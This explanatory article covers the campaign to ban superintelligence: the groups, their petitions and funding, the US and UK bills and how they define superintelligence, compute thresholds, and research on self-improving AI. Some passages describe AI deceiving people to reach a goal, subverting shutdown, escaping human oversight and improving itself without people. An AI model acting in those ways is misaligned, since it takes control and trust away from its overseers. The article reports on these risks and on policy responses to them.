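# The campaign against building superintelligence and its claim that society is unprepared for self-improving AI

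## The campaign groups and what they ask for

In the campaign against superintelligence, a small number of nonprofit groups are trying to persuade governments to ban, pause or slow the development of AI that would surpass people at nearly all mental work. The campaign grew out of two public appeals in 2023 and has since drawn in Nobel laureates, trade unions, evangelical leaders, members of several parliaments and others who agree on little else. The groups' central claim is that AI companies are working towards systems that could improve themselves, and that companies, governments and the public are not prepared to keep such systems under control.

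### The technology in question

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, such as the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. Each model is a neural network, which consists of a very long list of numbers, probably hundreds of billions or more, and a fixed procedure for combining them with an input to produce an output. The numbers start out random, so the first outputs are gibberish. To train the network, the developer's software feeds it a stretch of text, has it predict the next word or piece of a word, measures the error, and shifts every number slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Tens of thousands of specialised chips repeat this over trillions of words, often for months.

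Engineers then refine the raw model by training it further on examples of good answers. They also give it problems whose solutions a computer can check, such as writing a program that has to run, and adjust the model's numbers to make successful attempts more likely. Developers call the total arithmetic used in training "training compute" and measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP). Campaigners care about training compute because it roughly indicates how capable a model will be, and because a regulator could in principle know it before the model exists.

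No one writes an AI system's behaviour by hand, and researchers cannot yet reliably infer it from the system's numerical parameters. Alignment, the work of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend, therefore remains a research problem. Campaigners fear that if alignment fails badly enough, it will lead to a loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop the system.

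Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI about as capable as a person across most cognitive work. Superintelligence is AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, though the laws that campaigners and legislators have proposed define it differently. The route from AGI to superintelligence that worries the groups most is recursive self-improvement, a loop in which AI builds better AI, which is then better at building the next. People inside the industry describe the same loop. In November 2026 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned that forthcoming models could automate AI research and improve themselves beyond human ability, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. If the loop kept speeding up, it would become an intelligence explosion, which takes AI far past human ability in a short time. Much of the worry about readiness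 is about this speed, because legislatures and schools have adapted to technologies that took decades to spread, and an intelligence explosion might leave them only months.

### From a six-month pause to a prohibition

In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released its model GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), an American nonprofit, published an open letter. The signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They cited the risks of machine-made propaganda, job automation, human obsolescence and a loss of control over society. They wanted governments to impose a pause if the laboratories would not agree to one. More than 30,000 people signed.

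No major laboratory paused, and no government stepped in. *Yeni yapay zeka bildirisi beklenmedik kesimleri birleştirdi* (Cuthbertson, 2026) reports that the industry ignored the letter and some signatories went on to start AI ventures. Elon Musk, the best-known of them, founded the AI company xAI after signing, according to an AFP report published by TAG24 as *Left, right, and faithful unite in coalition demanding human control over AI*. An obvious weakness of the request was that a company that stopped alone would have lost ground to its rivals.

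Two months later, the Center for AI Safety, another American nonprofit, published its *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, a single sentence to the effect that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It does not call for a pause or a ban, which probably explains who was willing to sign. The signatories included Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the most cited researchers in the field, as well as Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Some newspapers questioned at the time whether the executives wanted good publicity, or regulation that suited them.

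The campaign still draws on the sentence. ControlAI, a group based in London, opens its website with the claim that top experts consider AI "an extinction risk on par with nuclear war". This overstates what the signatories said. They put extinction from AI on the same list of priorities as nuclear war, but did not say that the two risks were equally large. Their signatures also can't count as support for the prohibition that ControlAI demands, since three of them run companies that would have to stop work under it.

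On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published its *Statement on Superintelligence*, a 30-word call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The signatories want the prohibition to stay in place until scientists broadly agree that developers would build superintelligence "safely and controllably", and until there is also "strong public buy-in". They did not specify who would judge whether either condition is met. In a short preamble, the institute grants that AI tools may bring unprecedented health and prosperity, but notes that many leading companies have the stated goal of building superintelligence within the coming decade. It lists the concerns this raises, including economic obsolescence, lost civil liberties, national security risks and human extinction. The stated purpose is to create "common knowledge" that a growing number of experts and public figures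 oppose the rush to superintelligence, so the text is better read as a demonstration of how many people object than as a draft law. The institute was blunter in its press release, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, where it accused companies of pursuing the technology "without guardrails, oversight, or broad public consent".

Bengio and Hinton signed again. So did Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, the former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff Mike Mullen, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, the former Irish president Mary Robinson, and Prince Harry and his wife Meghan. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had not signed at the time of release. Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, both influential commentators on the American right, did sign. According to Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on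 development of AI 'superintelligence'*, the organisers hoped the two would help them reach Donald Trump's movement at a time when his White House was trying to loosen limits on AI.

The signatories interpreted the 30-word statement differently. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who had also signed the 2023 letter, wrote that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". He called it a proposal to require adequate safety measures for a technology that its own developers think might cause human extinction. People who want superintelligence never to exist can sign the same statement, which partly explains the breadth of the list.

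FLI's most recent large text is *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), published in March. A coalition of faith groups, unions, conservative media figures and progressive organisations wrote it in a series of workshops and ratified it in New Orleans, according to FLI's spokesman in *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026). Most of the declaration's 33 principles have nothing to do with superintelligence. They cover child protection, the labelling of AI-generated content, data rights, monopolies, and criminal penalties for executives whose systems cause catastrophic harm. One principle repeats the October 2025 prohibition on superintelligence, which could still be lifted given consensus and consent. Another, "No Reckless Architectures", matters more for self-improving AI. It rules out any design that would let an AI system copy itself, "autonomously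 self-improve", block attempts to switch it off, or command nuclear arms and other weapons of mass destruction. This principle includes no conditions for lifting it, so the declaration, read literally, would allow superintelligence one day but never a system built to improve itself without people.

It is hard to tell how firmly the coalition supports those two principles. FLI lists the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, an arm of the largest American union federation, among the declaration's supporters. The institute is more guarded in its own supplement. It supports "the spirit" of the principles and affirms the five headings under which they fall, then sets out eight policies of its own on subjects such as bargaining rights, copyright and training, none of which addresses superintelligence. FLI also published a poll of 1,004 likely voters with the declaration, in which 69% wanted superintelligence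 prohibited until someone proves it safe. The result agrees with the signatures, but the poll comes from the campaign's own side.

Cuthbertson reported that the organisers deliberately left out industry representatives who had taken part in earlier petitions. But the declaration's website now lists Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, alongside Bengio, Bannon and Rice.

### Counting the signatures

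Soon after the Statement on Superintelligence was released, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported over 50,000 signatures. The Future of Life Institute has since published two conflicting counts. Its list of open letters showed 134,015 signatures in June 2026, but the counter on the Statement's own website showed 71,390 in late July, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō. Neither page explains the difference. It is safe to say that more than 70,000 people have signed, and the true number may be nearly twice that.

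The declaration also has two totals, but these are easier to reconcile. The 908 people and 313 organisations counted on its website in late November 2026 are invited endorsers, prominent individuals and institutions whose identity FLI tries to verify. The public total had passed a million people by September, according to Scripps News' *Millions back demand for human control of AI as safety debate intensifies*. Most of them probably signed through Ekō's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a web page where anyone can add a name. That page focuses on billionaires racing to "conquer AI first", and people who sign it may not have read the declaration's 33 principles. The million names are therefore good evidence of public unease about AI companies, but weaker evidence of support for a ban on superintelligence.

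### The groups, their money and their aims

FLI is the largest of the groups and almost certainly the richest. Five people founded it in 2014, including the physicists Max Tegmark, now its chair, and Anthony Aguirre, now its chief executive. It has more than 35 full-time staff in the United States and Europe. It makes grants, lobbies, and publishes an index that grades AI companies on safety. By the end of 2022 it had received about 1,500 donations from individuals, and it has also received $1.9 million from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, according to EA Forum's *Future of Life Institute*. Its largest gift came in 2021, when Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave it digital tokens that made up most of its $665.8 million endowment that year.

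Some of this money now goes into advertising. In February 2026 FLI launched a campaign called Protect What's Human in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina, initially spending six or seven figures in each state. Hardin (2026) wrote in FLI's announcement, *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign*, that the campaign "could spend up to $8 million". News coverage dropped the "up to", and Combs (2026), in *'Protect what's human'*, called the campaign an $8 million "blitz". The advertising copy in the announcement is about the hands that built America, pride in a day's work and teaching a son right from wrong, and does not mention superintelligence or extinction. FLI evidently expects jobs and children to move voters in Iowa more than an intelligence explosion would, and it may well be right, but the advertisements therefore make a different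 argument from the Statement.

FLI is also asking government for something milder than the word "prohibition" suggests. Aguirre told Scripps News that before developers build a system, they should have to demonstrate to "someone who can say no" that they can control it. That amounts to a licensing regime, like the ones governments already run for medicines. He says the goal is to redirect AI development towards useful tools. World leaders at the United Nations called for a slower race in September 2026. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026) welcomed their talk of pacing and coordination but said that the urgency of the situation "requires practical solutions".

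ControlAI is stricter. It defines superintelligence as AI "more powerful than any individual, any company, or any nation", and thinks it could arrive before 2030. The group's *Superintelligent AI* argues that no method exists to contain such a system and that creating one anywhere could cause human extinction, so governments must prevent "anyone, anywhere" from building it. The demand has no end date and no condition for lifting it, so it is in effect a permanent ban. Aguirre endorses the campaign, but on terms closer to FLI's, under which superintelligence would first have to be safe, controllable and wanted by the public. Another endorser, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, argues on ControlAI's campaign page that people cannot verify systems that "evolve their own code", and calls for hard limits now on recursively self-improving AI.

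ControlAI campaigns by talking to legislators one at a time. It reports that it has briefed more than 400 of them in the United States, Britain, Canada and Germany since November 2024, and that more than 125 British and more than 30 Canadian lawmakers support its campaign. These are the group's own figures, but it publishes the British supporters' names.

Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, started PauseAI in 2023. Its volunteers hold protests and write to politicians in several countries. They want an international treaty that halts the training of the most powerful general systems until developers know how to make them safe and governments can put them under democratic control. FLI's 2023 letter called for a similar halt, but a voluntary one of six months.

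The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley is the oldest and most pessimistic of the groups. It spent years on the mathematics of alignment, concluded that the field would not solve the problem in time, and began arguing its case to the public. Its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and its president, Nate Soares, defend the claim in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. MIRI wants an internationally enforced halt, which it expects might have to last decades. Like PauseAI, it depends on private donors.

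Two newer groups have different aims. Evitable, founded by the machine-learning researcher David Krueger, aims to organise the public against the race to superintelligence. Its name is a reply to people who call the technology inevitable. The Alliance for Secure AI, led by the Republican strategist Brendan Steinhauser, has focused on enforceable safety rules and on warning the public, especially conservatives, about what advanced AI could do. A company could comply with such rules and still build frontier models, which MIRI's proposed halt would not allow.

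Other campaigners ask only for a slower pace. The Center for AI Safety is collecting names for Team Human's *#TeamHuman* pledge, led by online video creators with a combined 300 million subscribers. The creators call for "a global slowdown through international agreements".

Opponents rarely make these distinctions. AFP reported that prominent figures in Silicon Valley and the White House dismiss FLI's work as "doomerism" that would slow innovation and hand the lead to China. Other critics distrust the AI companies as much as the campaigners do. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, quoted by Common Dreams, thinks that superintelligence is not coming at all and that the danger comes from the people who control the software.

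Recursive self-improvement became more central to the campaign during 2026. In November, days before Anthropic's shares were due to start trading, at least 80 researchers, executives and academics, including Tegmark, signed what became known as the "misanthropic statement". They accused Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI that could escape human control "yet races to build it first", according to The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026). Tegmark also alleged that the company presents its work on self-improvement to prospective investors as a competitive advantage. Anthropic did not immediately respond to the newspaper's request for comment.

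## What counts as superintelligence in the proposed bans

Two bills, one American and one British, would make it a crime to develop superintelligence. The maximum sentence is 20 years in prison under the American bill and life under a published draft of the British one. The people who signed FLI's Statement on Superintelligence could each understand the word in their own way, but a criminal law has to define the word more precisely, because engineers facing these penalties would need to know in advance which systems the law covers.

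In September 2026, Donald Trump announced that American government documents would replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. This makes the word vaguer, because it would then cover even simple AI systems such as spam filters.

The campaign usually uses the definition in FLI's statement, which has no legal force. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, proposed the American ban, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the British ban, which ControlAI drafted. In September 2025, the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal introduced a third bill, S. 2938, which defines superintelligence at some length but would not ban it. None of the three bills has become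 law.

### Ability and power

FLI's preamble describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". To qualify, a system would have to be clearly better than the best person in each field at nearly every cognitive task.

Other definitions by ability are looser. In *Superintelligence and Law*, the legal scholar Kolt (2026) uses the term for AI agents that can "generally outperform humans" in cognitive tasks and economically valuable activities, but this leaves open which humans. A model might know more law than almost any member of the public and still do worse legal work than a good barrister. In a House of Lords debate in January 2026, Lord Tarassenko preferred a Google DeepMind scale that ranks AI on five levels of human cognitive ability, with an unskilled person at level 1 (Parallel Parliament, *Superintelligent AI Debate*,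 2026). A scale like this at least requires its users to specify which people they are comparing AI with.

In the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), the formal title of S. 2938, Hawley and Blumenthal set three conditions, and a system has to meet all of them:

- It can operate autonomously and effectively for long stretches, in open-ended environments and in pursuit of broad objectives.
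- It can match or exceed human cognitive performance across most domains or tasks, including decision-making, learning and adaptive behaviour.
- It can potentially change or improve itself without help, and this "could plausibly circumvent human control or oversight", with grave risks to humanity.

A system also qualifies if someone could easily modify it to meet the conditions. The bill's definition is the only one that makes self-improvement part of superintelligence. This has little practical effect, because the bill sets up a testing programme and officials would mainly use the definition to know what to watch for. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) treats it as a bill about disclosure and evaluation.

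Sobel's bill defines superintelligence by the damage a system could do rather than by its intelligence. The published draft, ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, describes a superintelligence as an AI system that can do "serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom" because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the human authorities. The draft lists these as the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police. The definition had hardly changed when Sobel introduced the bill in September 2026. The later version, quoted in Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, has "capability" in place of "capabilities".

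Sobel told Parliament that superintelligent AI would be able to improve itself, replicate itself and resist attempts to shut it down. His bill's definition includes none of these abilities, so it would not cover a system that had all of them but posed no threat to the state. He had earlier backed an amendment with a stricter test. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* explains that the amendment covered systems that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". A system would have had to be able to do all three, whereas under the bill serious damage to one country's security is enough.

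Sanders and Casar define superintelligence by either capability or power. Their ban would cover a system that is capable enough, even if it is harmless, or powerful enough, even if it is mediocre at most things.

Definitions by ability are easier to test, since examiners can set a model problems and compare its answers with people's. But they don't measure the danger that campaigners fear, and could send engineers to prison for building a machine that only writes better contracts than lawyers do. A definition by power addresses that danger, but no laboratory can test it directly, because that would mean letting the system try to overthrow a government. Regulators would have to infer whether a system qualifies from tests of narrower skills such as hacking and persuasion.

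### How the American wording changed

Sanders announced his bill on 3 September 2026, three weeks before he introduced it. Sanders and Casar's one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as an AI system able to "match or exceed" human cognitive performance over "a broad range of domains or tasks". The definition also covers any system that "can easily be modified" to do so, and systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, "including by overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government".

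Much of this definition seems to come from the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, since the phrases about matching human performance and about easy modification are nearly identical. But Sanders and Casar's summary doesn't require the system to work autonomously or be able to modify itself, and it replaces the bill's "most domains or tasks" with "a broad range". Each of these changes widens the definition.

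The summary of the proposed ban covered much more than superintelligence. It included systems that match people across a broad range of tasks, which is roughly what the industry calls AGI, and arguably something less, because a broad range need not be a majority. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra the day the ban was announced. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the model could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. If the summary had been law, his statement could have been used as evidence that the model was banned.

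Sanders's office also sent out a different wording that day. Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’* quotes a statement about systems that "surpass human intelligence", have the capacity to overthrow human governments, or have dangerous abilities such as subverting shutdown commands. Surpassing human intelligence is a higher bar than matching it, so the office was describing two different bans. It was still calling the bill forthcoming, and the drafters had probably not settled which threshold to use.

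The bill's definition of superintelligence was settled by 23 September. The announcement of the bill's introduction, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted, defines it as AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains". AI that only matches people no longer qualifies, and "most domains" has replaced "a broad range". The clause on power now includes destroying humanity as well as disempowering it. It still mentions overthrowing the federal government but no longer mentions undermining it, which could have covered an effective disinformation campaign.

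The announcement also omits the phrase about easy modification, but this may mean little because the announcement is a summary. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), a report in the Los Angeles Times by the Associated Press, which saw the bill first, describes a system able to "plan and execute" humanity's destruction or disempowerment. The announcement leaves out those words, so the bill itself is evidently fuller. The reports agree on the main point. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, which describes the House version, also refers to AI that surpasses human abilities "across most fields".

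The September changes matter most for systems at about human level. The earlier wording would have permanently banned AGI, which several companies say they are close to building. The later wording would permanently ban AGI only if it had the power to disempower humanity. Companies building any other AGI would face only the bill's temporary pause and licensing rules.

### Four test cases

No court has interpreted any of these definitions. On the most natural reading, they would treat four kinds of system as follows.

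| System | FLI's statement | Sanders–Casar, 3 September | Sanders–Casar, 23 September | Sobel | Hawley–Blumenthal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess program | No | No | No | No | No |
| Model superhuman in mathematics, unreliable in office work | No | Arguable | No | Only if its mathematics threatened the state | No |
| Large group of agents, each below human level | Unclear | Yes, if powerful enough together | Yes, if powerful enough together | Yes, if powerful enough together | Unclear |
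| Current frontier model with extra tools | No | Probably | Probably not | Arguable | Arguable |

None of the definitions covers a chess program, even though one running on a phone can beat any human player, because each definition requires either breadth or power. Leaving out the words about breadth causes problems, because a hostile lawyer could apply "surpass human intelligence", the phrase from Sanders's office, to a pocket calculator.

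Suppose a model proves theorems no mathematician can prove, but loses track of a spreadsheet or invents the minutes of a meeting. It would not count as superintelligence under FLI's definition or the later Sanders–Casar wording, because mathematics is not most of the mental work people do. It would fall outside the Hawley–Blumenthal definition for the same reason, and probably also because it can't be trusted to work alone for long. The wording of 3 September is more likely to cover it. Mathematics includes many tasks, and a model that good at it would probably also write software and solve physics problems well. A prosecutor could argue that this is a broad range of tasks, and the model's poor office work would be no defence. Under Sobel's bill, the test would be what the mathematics makes possible. If the model could break the ciphers that protect military communications, it might count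 as a superintelligence in Britain even if it couldn't do basic office work.

Groups of agents are already a practical problem. In July 2026, more than a thousand of OpenAI's agents were involved in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as Axios noted in its report on the Sanders bill. In the test case, each agent is assumed to be less capable than a person and would pass inspection on its own, so the legal issue is whether a thousand of them make up one system.

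FLI's statement does not settle whether a group of AI agents should be assessed together or separately. Hawley and Blumenthal define an "AI system" as "a particular model, program, or tool", which suggests counting the agents one by one. But their definition of superintelligence refers to "artificial intelligence", which they define as a "technology", and that could include the whole group. Courts in both countries normally read the singular in a statute as including the plural, but that rule does not determine whether the agents' abilities add up. Definitions based on power work better for groups, because if the agents could together paralyse the police, it would hardly matter how clever each of them was. ControlAI's draft defines an AI system as one that adapts its behaviour in ways its developers did not fully specify, which does not require a single model.

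The hardest case is a current frontier model that someone has given tools, such as a web browser, a place to run code and access to a company's accounts. Tools can greatly increase what a model can do without changing the model itself. The wording about easy modification matters because without it, a developer could submit the bare model for testing and let customers add the tools later.

Such a system does not significantly outperform every human at nearly everything, so it falls short of FLI's definition. Whether it exceeds people in most domains is arguable, but it probably does not while it still makes mistakes that a competent employee would not. If Brockman was right about Astra, however, it matches people in most domains, which would satisfy both the earlier Sanders–Casar wording and the second Hawley–Blumenthal condition. Whether it counts under Hawley–Blumenthal would then depend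 on the remaining conditions. The one on self-modification is easy to meet, because the system need only "potentially" have a capacity that could "plausibly" get around human control.

Under Sobel's bill, whether an AI system counts as superintelligence depends on the meaning of "circumvent". A system that could break into a government network unnoticed would be able to circumvent the intelligence services, and the damage could be serious. Sobel presumably has something much larger in mind, which he described to Parliament as a "rogue power stationed inside our data centres", but the bill's definition also covers less powerful systems.

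### The list of precursor characteristics

Partly because superintelligence is so hard to define, both bans also cover capabilities that might lead to it. Sanders and Casar call these "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), they include a system's capacity to "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify its own functions. Hawley and Blumenthal treat self-modification as part of superintelligence, but it is enough by itself to bring a system under the Sanders–Casar list. Casar told reporters that his bill targets recursive self-improvement, and said in the announcement that it would immediately halt "the capacity for AI to develop new AI instead of humans".

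Accounts differ on what would happen to a system with one of these characteristics. Roll Call describes a ban, while *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, in Tom's Guide, says the bill would "restrict" certain systems with dangerous capabilities and would not automatically prohibit every existing chatbot. The new department would, among other tasks, supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, so developers could perhaps keep a system after removing them.

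The difference matters because the characteristic about deceiving humans, read literally, describes products already on the market. Out-Law mentions recent disclosures by AI companies and Britain's AI Security Institute, including a case in which an AI tool used deceptive practices to reach its objective. A ban on any model with the capacity to deceive would cover nearly all frontier models. If developers instead had to remove that capacity, they would have to show that they had trained deception out of their models, and alignment researchers do not yet know how to do that reliably. The sponsors would need to set a threshold for how much deception counts and how capable it must be.

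The British draft covers precursors in more detail. ControlAI sorts them into resources, skills and "accelerants", and the Home Secretary would set the details by regulation. Compute is the only resource the draft names. Large suppliers would have to record who uses it and for what, but the draft sets no maximum amount of compute.

The four named skills are hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology such as biological weapons. A skill counts only if the system can exercise it "independently", with no meaningful human direction over the steps that produce the result. Developers would have to take precautions against any "material" improvement in these skills, meaning one that an expert evaluator would consider meaningful. Deliberately producing such an improvement would count as facilitating the development of superintelligence, which is an offence in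 itself. ControlAI has tried to keep ordinary business outside these clauses. Persuasion, for example, counts as manipulation only if it leads people to foreseeably harmful acts, and the definition excludes protected political expression. The clause on money looks broader. It covers any ability to independently obtain enough money to buy services or hire staff, so a successful automated trading program might qualify.

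The draft names one accelerant, automated AI research and development. It would be a crime to work towards having AI systems carry out a substantial part of AI research with "material autonomy", with the same maximum sentence as for building a superintelligence. An AI system has material autonomy if it influences the aims, designs or methods of the research and no person has specified or approved them before each material stage. This clause bears most directly on self-improving AI, but a laboratory could avoid it in an obvious way, by letting AI systems propose and run everything while an employee signed off the plan at each stage. It would be hard to prove whether the employee had understood the plan. Under the draft's definition of precursor skills, a "nominal or perfunctory" human role does not count, but ControlAI did not repeat those words in the clause on automated research.

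### Compute thresholds

A law can avoid judging a model's capability by regulating any model trained with more than a set amount of compute. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill sets this threshold at 10^26 operations. The Standard reports that the pause in the Sanders–Casar bill covers systems trained with at least 10^25, a threshold ten times lower. That threshold applies only to the pause, not to the separate permanent ban.

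Unofficial estimates put the training compute of GPT-4 at about 2 × 10^25 operations and that of Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10^26. Dividing each figure by the two thresholds gives the following ratios.

| Model | Estimated training compute | Against 10^25 (Sanders–Casar pause) | Against 10^26 (Hawley–Blumenthal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2 × 10^25 | 2 times the threshold: covered | 0.2 times the threshold: not covered |
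| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | 50 times the threshold: covered | 5 times the threshold: covered |

These results would hold even if the estimates were fairly inaccurate. GPT-4 would escape the lower threshold only if its true figure were less than half the estimate, and Grok 4 would escape the higher one only if its true figure were no more than a fifth of the estimate.

The Sanders–Casar pause would cover models like those companies were already selling in early 2023. During the pause, as The Standard describes it, developers could not train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy one they had not yet released. A company could apparently keep offering an already released model of GPT-4's size but could not improve it. The Hawley–Blumenthal threshold would apply only to larger models.

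Unlike any test for superintelligence, a compute threshold requires only simple arithmetic, which a developer can do before training starts. Suppose a company plans to run 100,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, for a total of 4 × 10^19 a second. The run would pass 10^25 operations after about three days and 10^26 after about 29. An inspector who knew the number of chips and the length of the run could do the same calculation.

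However, the compute threshold is a poor guide to danger, as the four test cases show. It correctly excludes a chess program, which needs little compute. The mathematics model might need a great deal, so the threshold would cover it even if it were harmless. A thousand copies of one model still count as a single training run, and a group of different small models could all stay below the threshold. Adding tools to a frontier model requires no training. Developers also keep learning to get more from the same amount of compute, so a fixed threshold gradually lets more capable models through.

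The Sanders–Casar bill would have the secretary of the new department adjust the threshold every year. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would let the Secretary of Energy propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress passed a joint resolution approving it. Annual adjustments by the secretary can keep up with the technology but give one official a lot of power over an industry, while waiting for Congress may well be too slow.

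### Drawing the line

Opponents of a ban argue that no test separates superintelligence from advanced AI. Capabilities tend to grow gradually and unevenly, so a model may be far ahead of people in one field and behind them in another, and nothing marks the point at which it becomes superintelligent. Testing a finished system also comes too late for a law meant to stop anyone from building it. In the Sanders–Casar bill, for example, a change of wording between 3 and 23 September moved the best existing models from probably inside the permanent ban to probably outside it, although the models had become no more or less dangerous.

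Vagueness is a weak objection to a resolution or a treaty preamble, but a serious one to a law with long prison terms. American courts strike down criminal statutes so vague that ordinary people can't tell what they forbid. "Exceeds human cognitive performance across most domains" doesn't specify which humans, which domains or who measures the performance.

Supporters reply that the law often regulates the steps towards a harmful thing when the thing itself is hard to catch in time. American pharmacies keep some cold medicines behind the counter because criminals can turn them into methamphetamine. Nuclear inspectors track enriched uranium long before anyone has built a bomb. The federal ban on assault weapons, in force from 1994 to 2004, listed certain models by name and described others by their features, such as a folding stock, without relying on a theory of what makes a rifle an assault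 weapon. On this view, a bill's definition of superintelligence states the purpose of the law, and regulators enforce the precursor list and the compute threshold day to day.

The reply is sound as far as it goes, but its analogies don't fit AI equally well. Uranium suits this kind of law because inspectors can measure its enrichment and physicists know what level a weapon requires. No AI precursor has both properties. Compute is easy to measure but only loosely related to danger, and evaluators disagree about how to measure hacking and automated research, which are more closely related. The assault weapons ban is a closer comparison but not an encouraging one, because manufacturers removed the listed features and kept selling much the same rifles. An AI company could do something similar by having an employee approve each stage of an automated research programme.

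Regulating precursors also restricts much more than superintelligence. A ban on material improvements in hacking skill would affect companies that train models to find and repair security flaws, because attack and defence use the same skill. ControlAI's draft is meant to limit this by requiring the Home Secretary to explain to Parliament how each precaution reduces a stated risk and why the precautions restrict no more than that risk requires. Supporters of a ban still have to defend these wider restrictions on their merits, not just by appealing to the horror of superintelligence.

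The British draft also answers the objection by relying on what developers intend. It would make it an offence to engage deliberately in activities "designed to develop" a superintelligence, or to be reckless about the risk of developing one. Murder law works without a precise account of when life ends because the accused usually knew what he was doing, and several AI companies have said they want to build superintelligence. But the companies mean AI of very great ability, while the draft forbids AI that can defeat the state, which no company has announced as its goal. A prosecutor would have to show that the developer was at least reckless about the risk that building the first would lead to the second, and campaigners and companies disagree about that risk.

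## What self-improving AI means and how far it has come

Campaigners' phrases for self-improving AI, such as Yampolskiy's "evolve their own code", cover at least five different things if read loosely, and ordinary websites have used some of these for years. Campaigners worry most about a loop in which AI builds better AI with no human involved. As far as anyone outside the AI companies can tell, nobody has built that yet.

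### Five kinds of learning and improvement

Learning patterns from data without labels is the least alarming of the five. All of today's chatbots begin this way: they learn to predict the next word, and the text itself supplies the right answers. Engineers, not the model, pick the text, design the network and decide when to stop.

In self-directed learning, a system chooses what to practise or which data to learn from, often by trial and error. AlphaZero, a game-playing program that DeepMind introduced in 2017, started with only the rules of chess and played millions of games against itself, so its opponent improved as it did. Researchers have since tried something similar with language models. The Chinese technology blogger 卡皮巴拉在硅谷 (2026), in *AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？*, describes two such projects, both still only research: R-Zero, in which AI sets itself problems and tries to solve them, and SEAL,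 in which a model writes its own study material and trains on it. Unlike AlphaZero, which could use the rules of chess to determine who won, R-Zero has to train on its own answers without confirmation that they are right, and these answers can become less reliable over time.

Learning after release is common in some products but rare in chatbots. Recommender systems update daily based on what people click. The numbers in a chatbot's network normally stay fixed until the company trains a new version. Many chatbots keep notes on earlier conversations, but the notes only change what the model reads.

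Leading AI companies now also use AI every day to do research under human direction. Software agents write code, set up experiments and watch training runs for faults, while people choose the questions and judge the answers. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, searches for better computer programs, including some that help train AI models.

A closed loop would go further. Without human involvement, AI would decide what to try, do the research, test the results and build a successor that would repeat the process. The nearest public example is AIDE², a system from the start-up Weco, which published its results in July 2026. One AI agent spent eight days rewriting another's code unattended and produced a version that beat the one human engineers had tuned for two years. According to 虎嗅网's *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* (2026), the run yielded seven successive improvements, and the gains carried over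 to tasks the system had not seen.

AIDE² is still a long way from what campaigners fear. People set its goal, its tests and its budget, and the agent rewrote the software around a language model but did not change the model itself. Weco also did not show that the improved agent was better at improving agents, which would make the process recursive. The company claims only the lowest of three levels of recursive self-improvement.

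The A-Evolve-Training system came closer to changing the model itself. It tried different ways of training a language model with 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in its network) and used each result to choose the next experiment. After four rounds, the model's test scores had risen slightly, according to UA.News' *Chinese researchers propose five levels of AI self-improvement*. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen, 2026), a survey that has not been peer reviewed, concludes that a few systems have become better at producing their own next update in limited settings. Wen found no study establishing that any system's self-improvement reliably accelerates.

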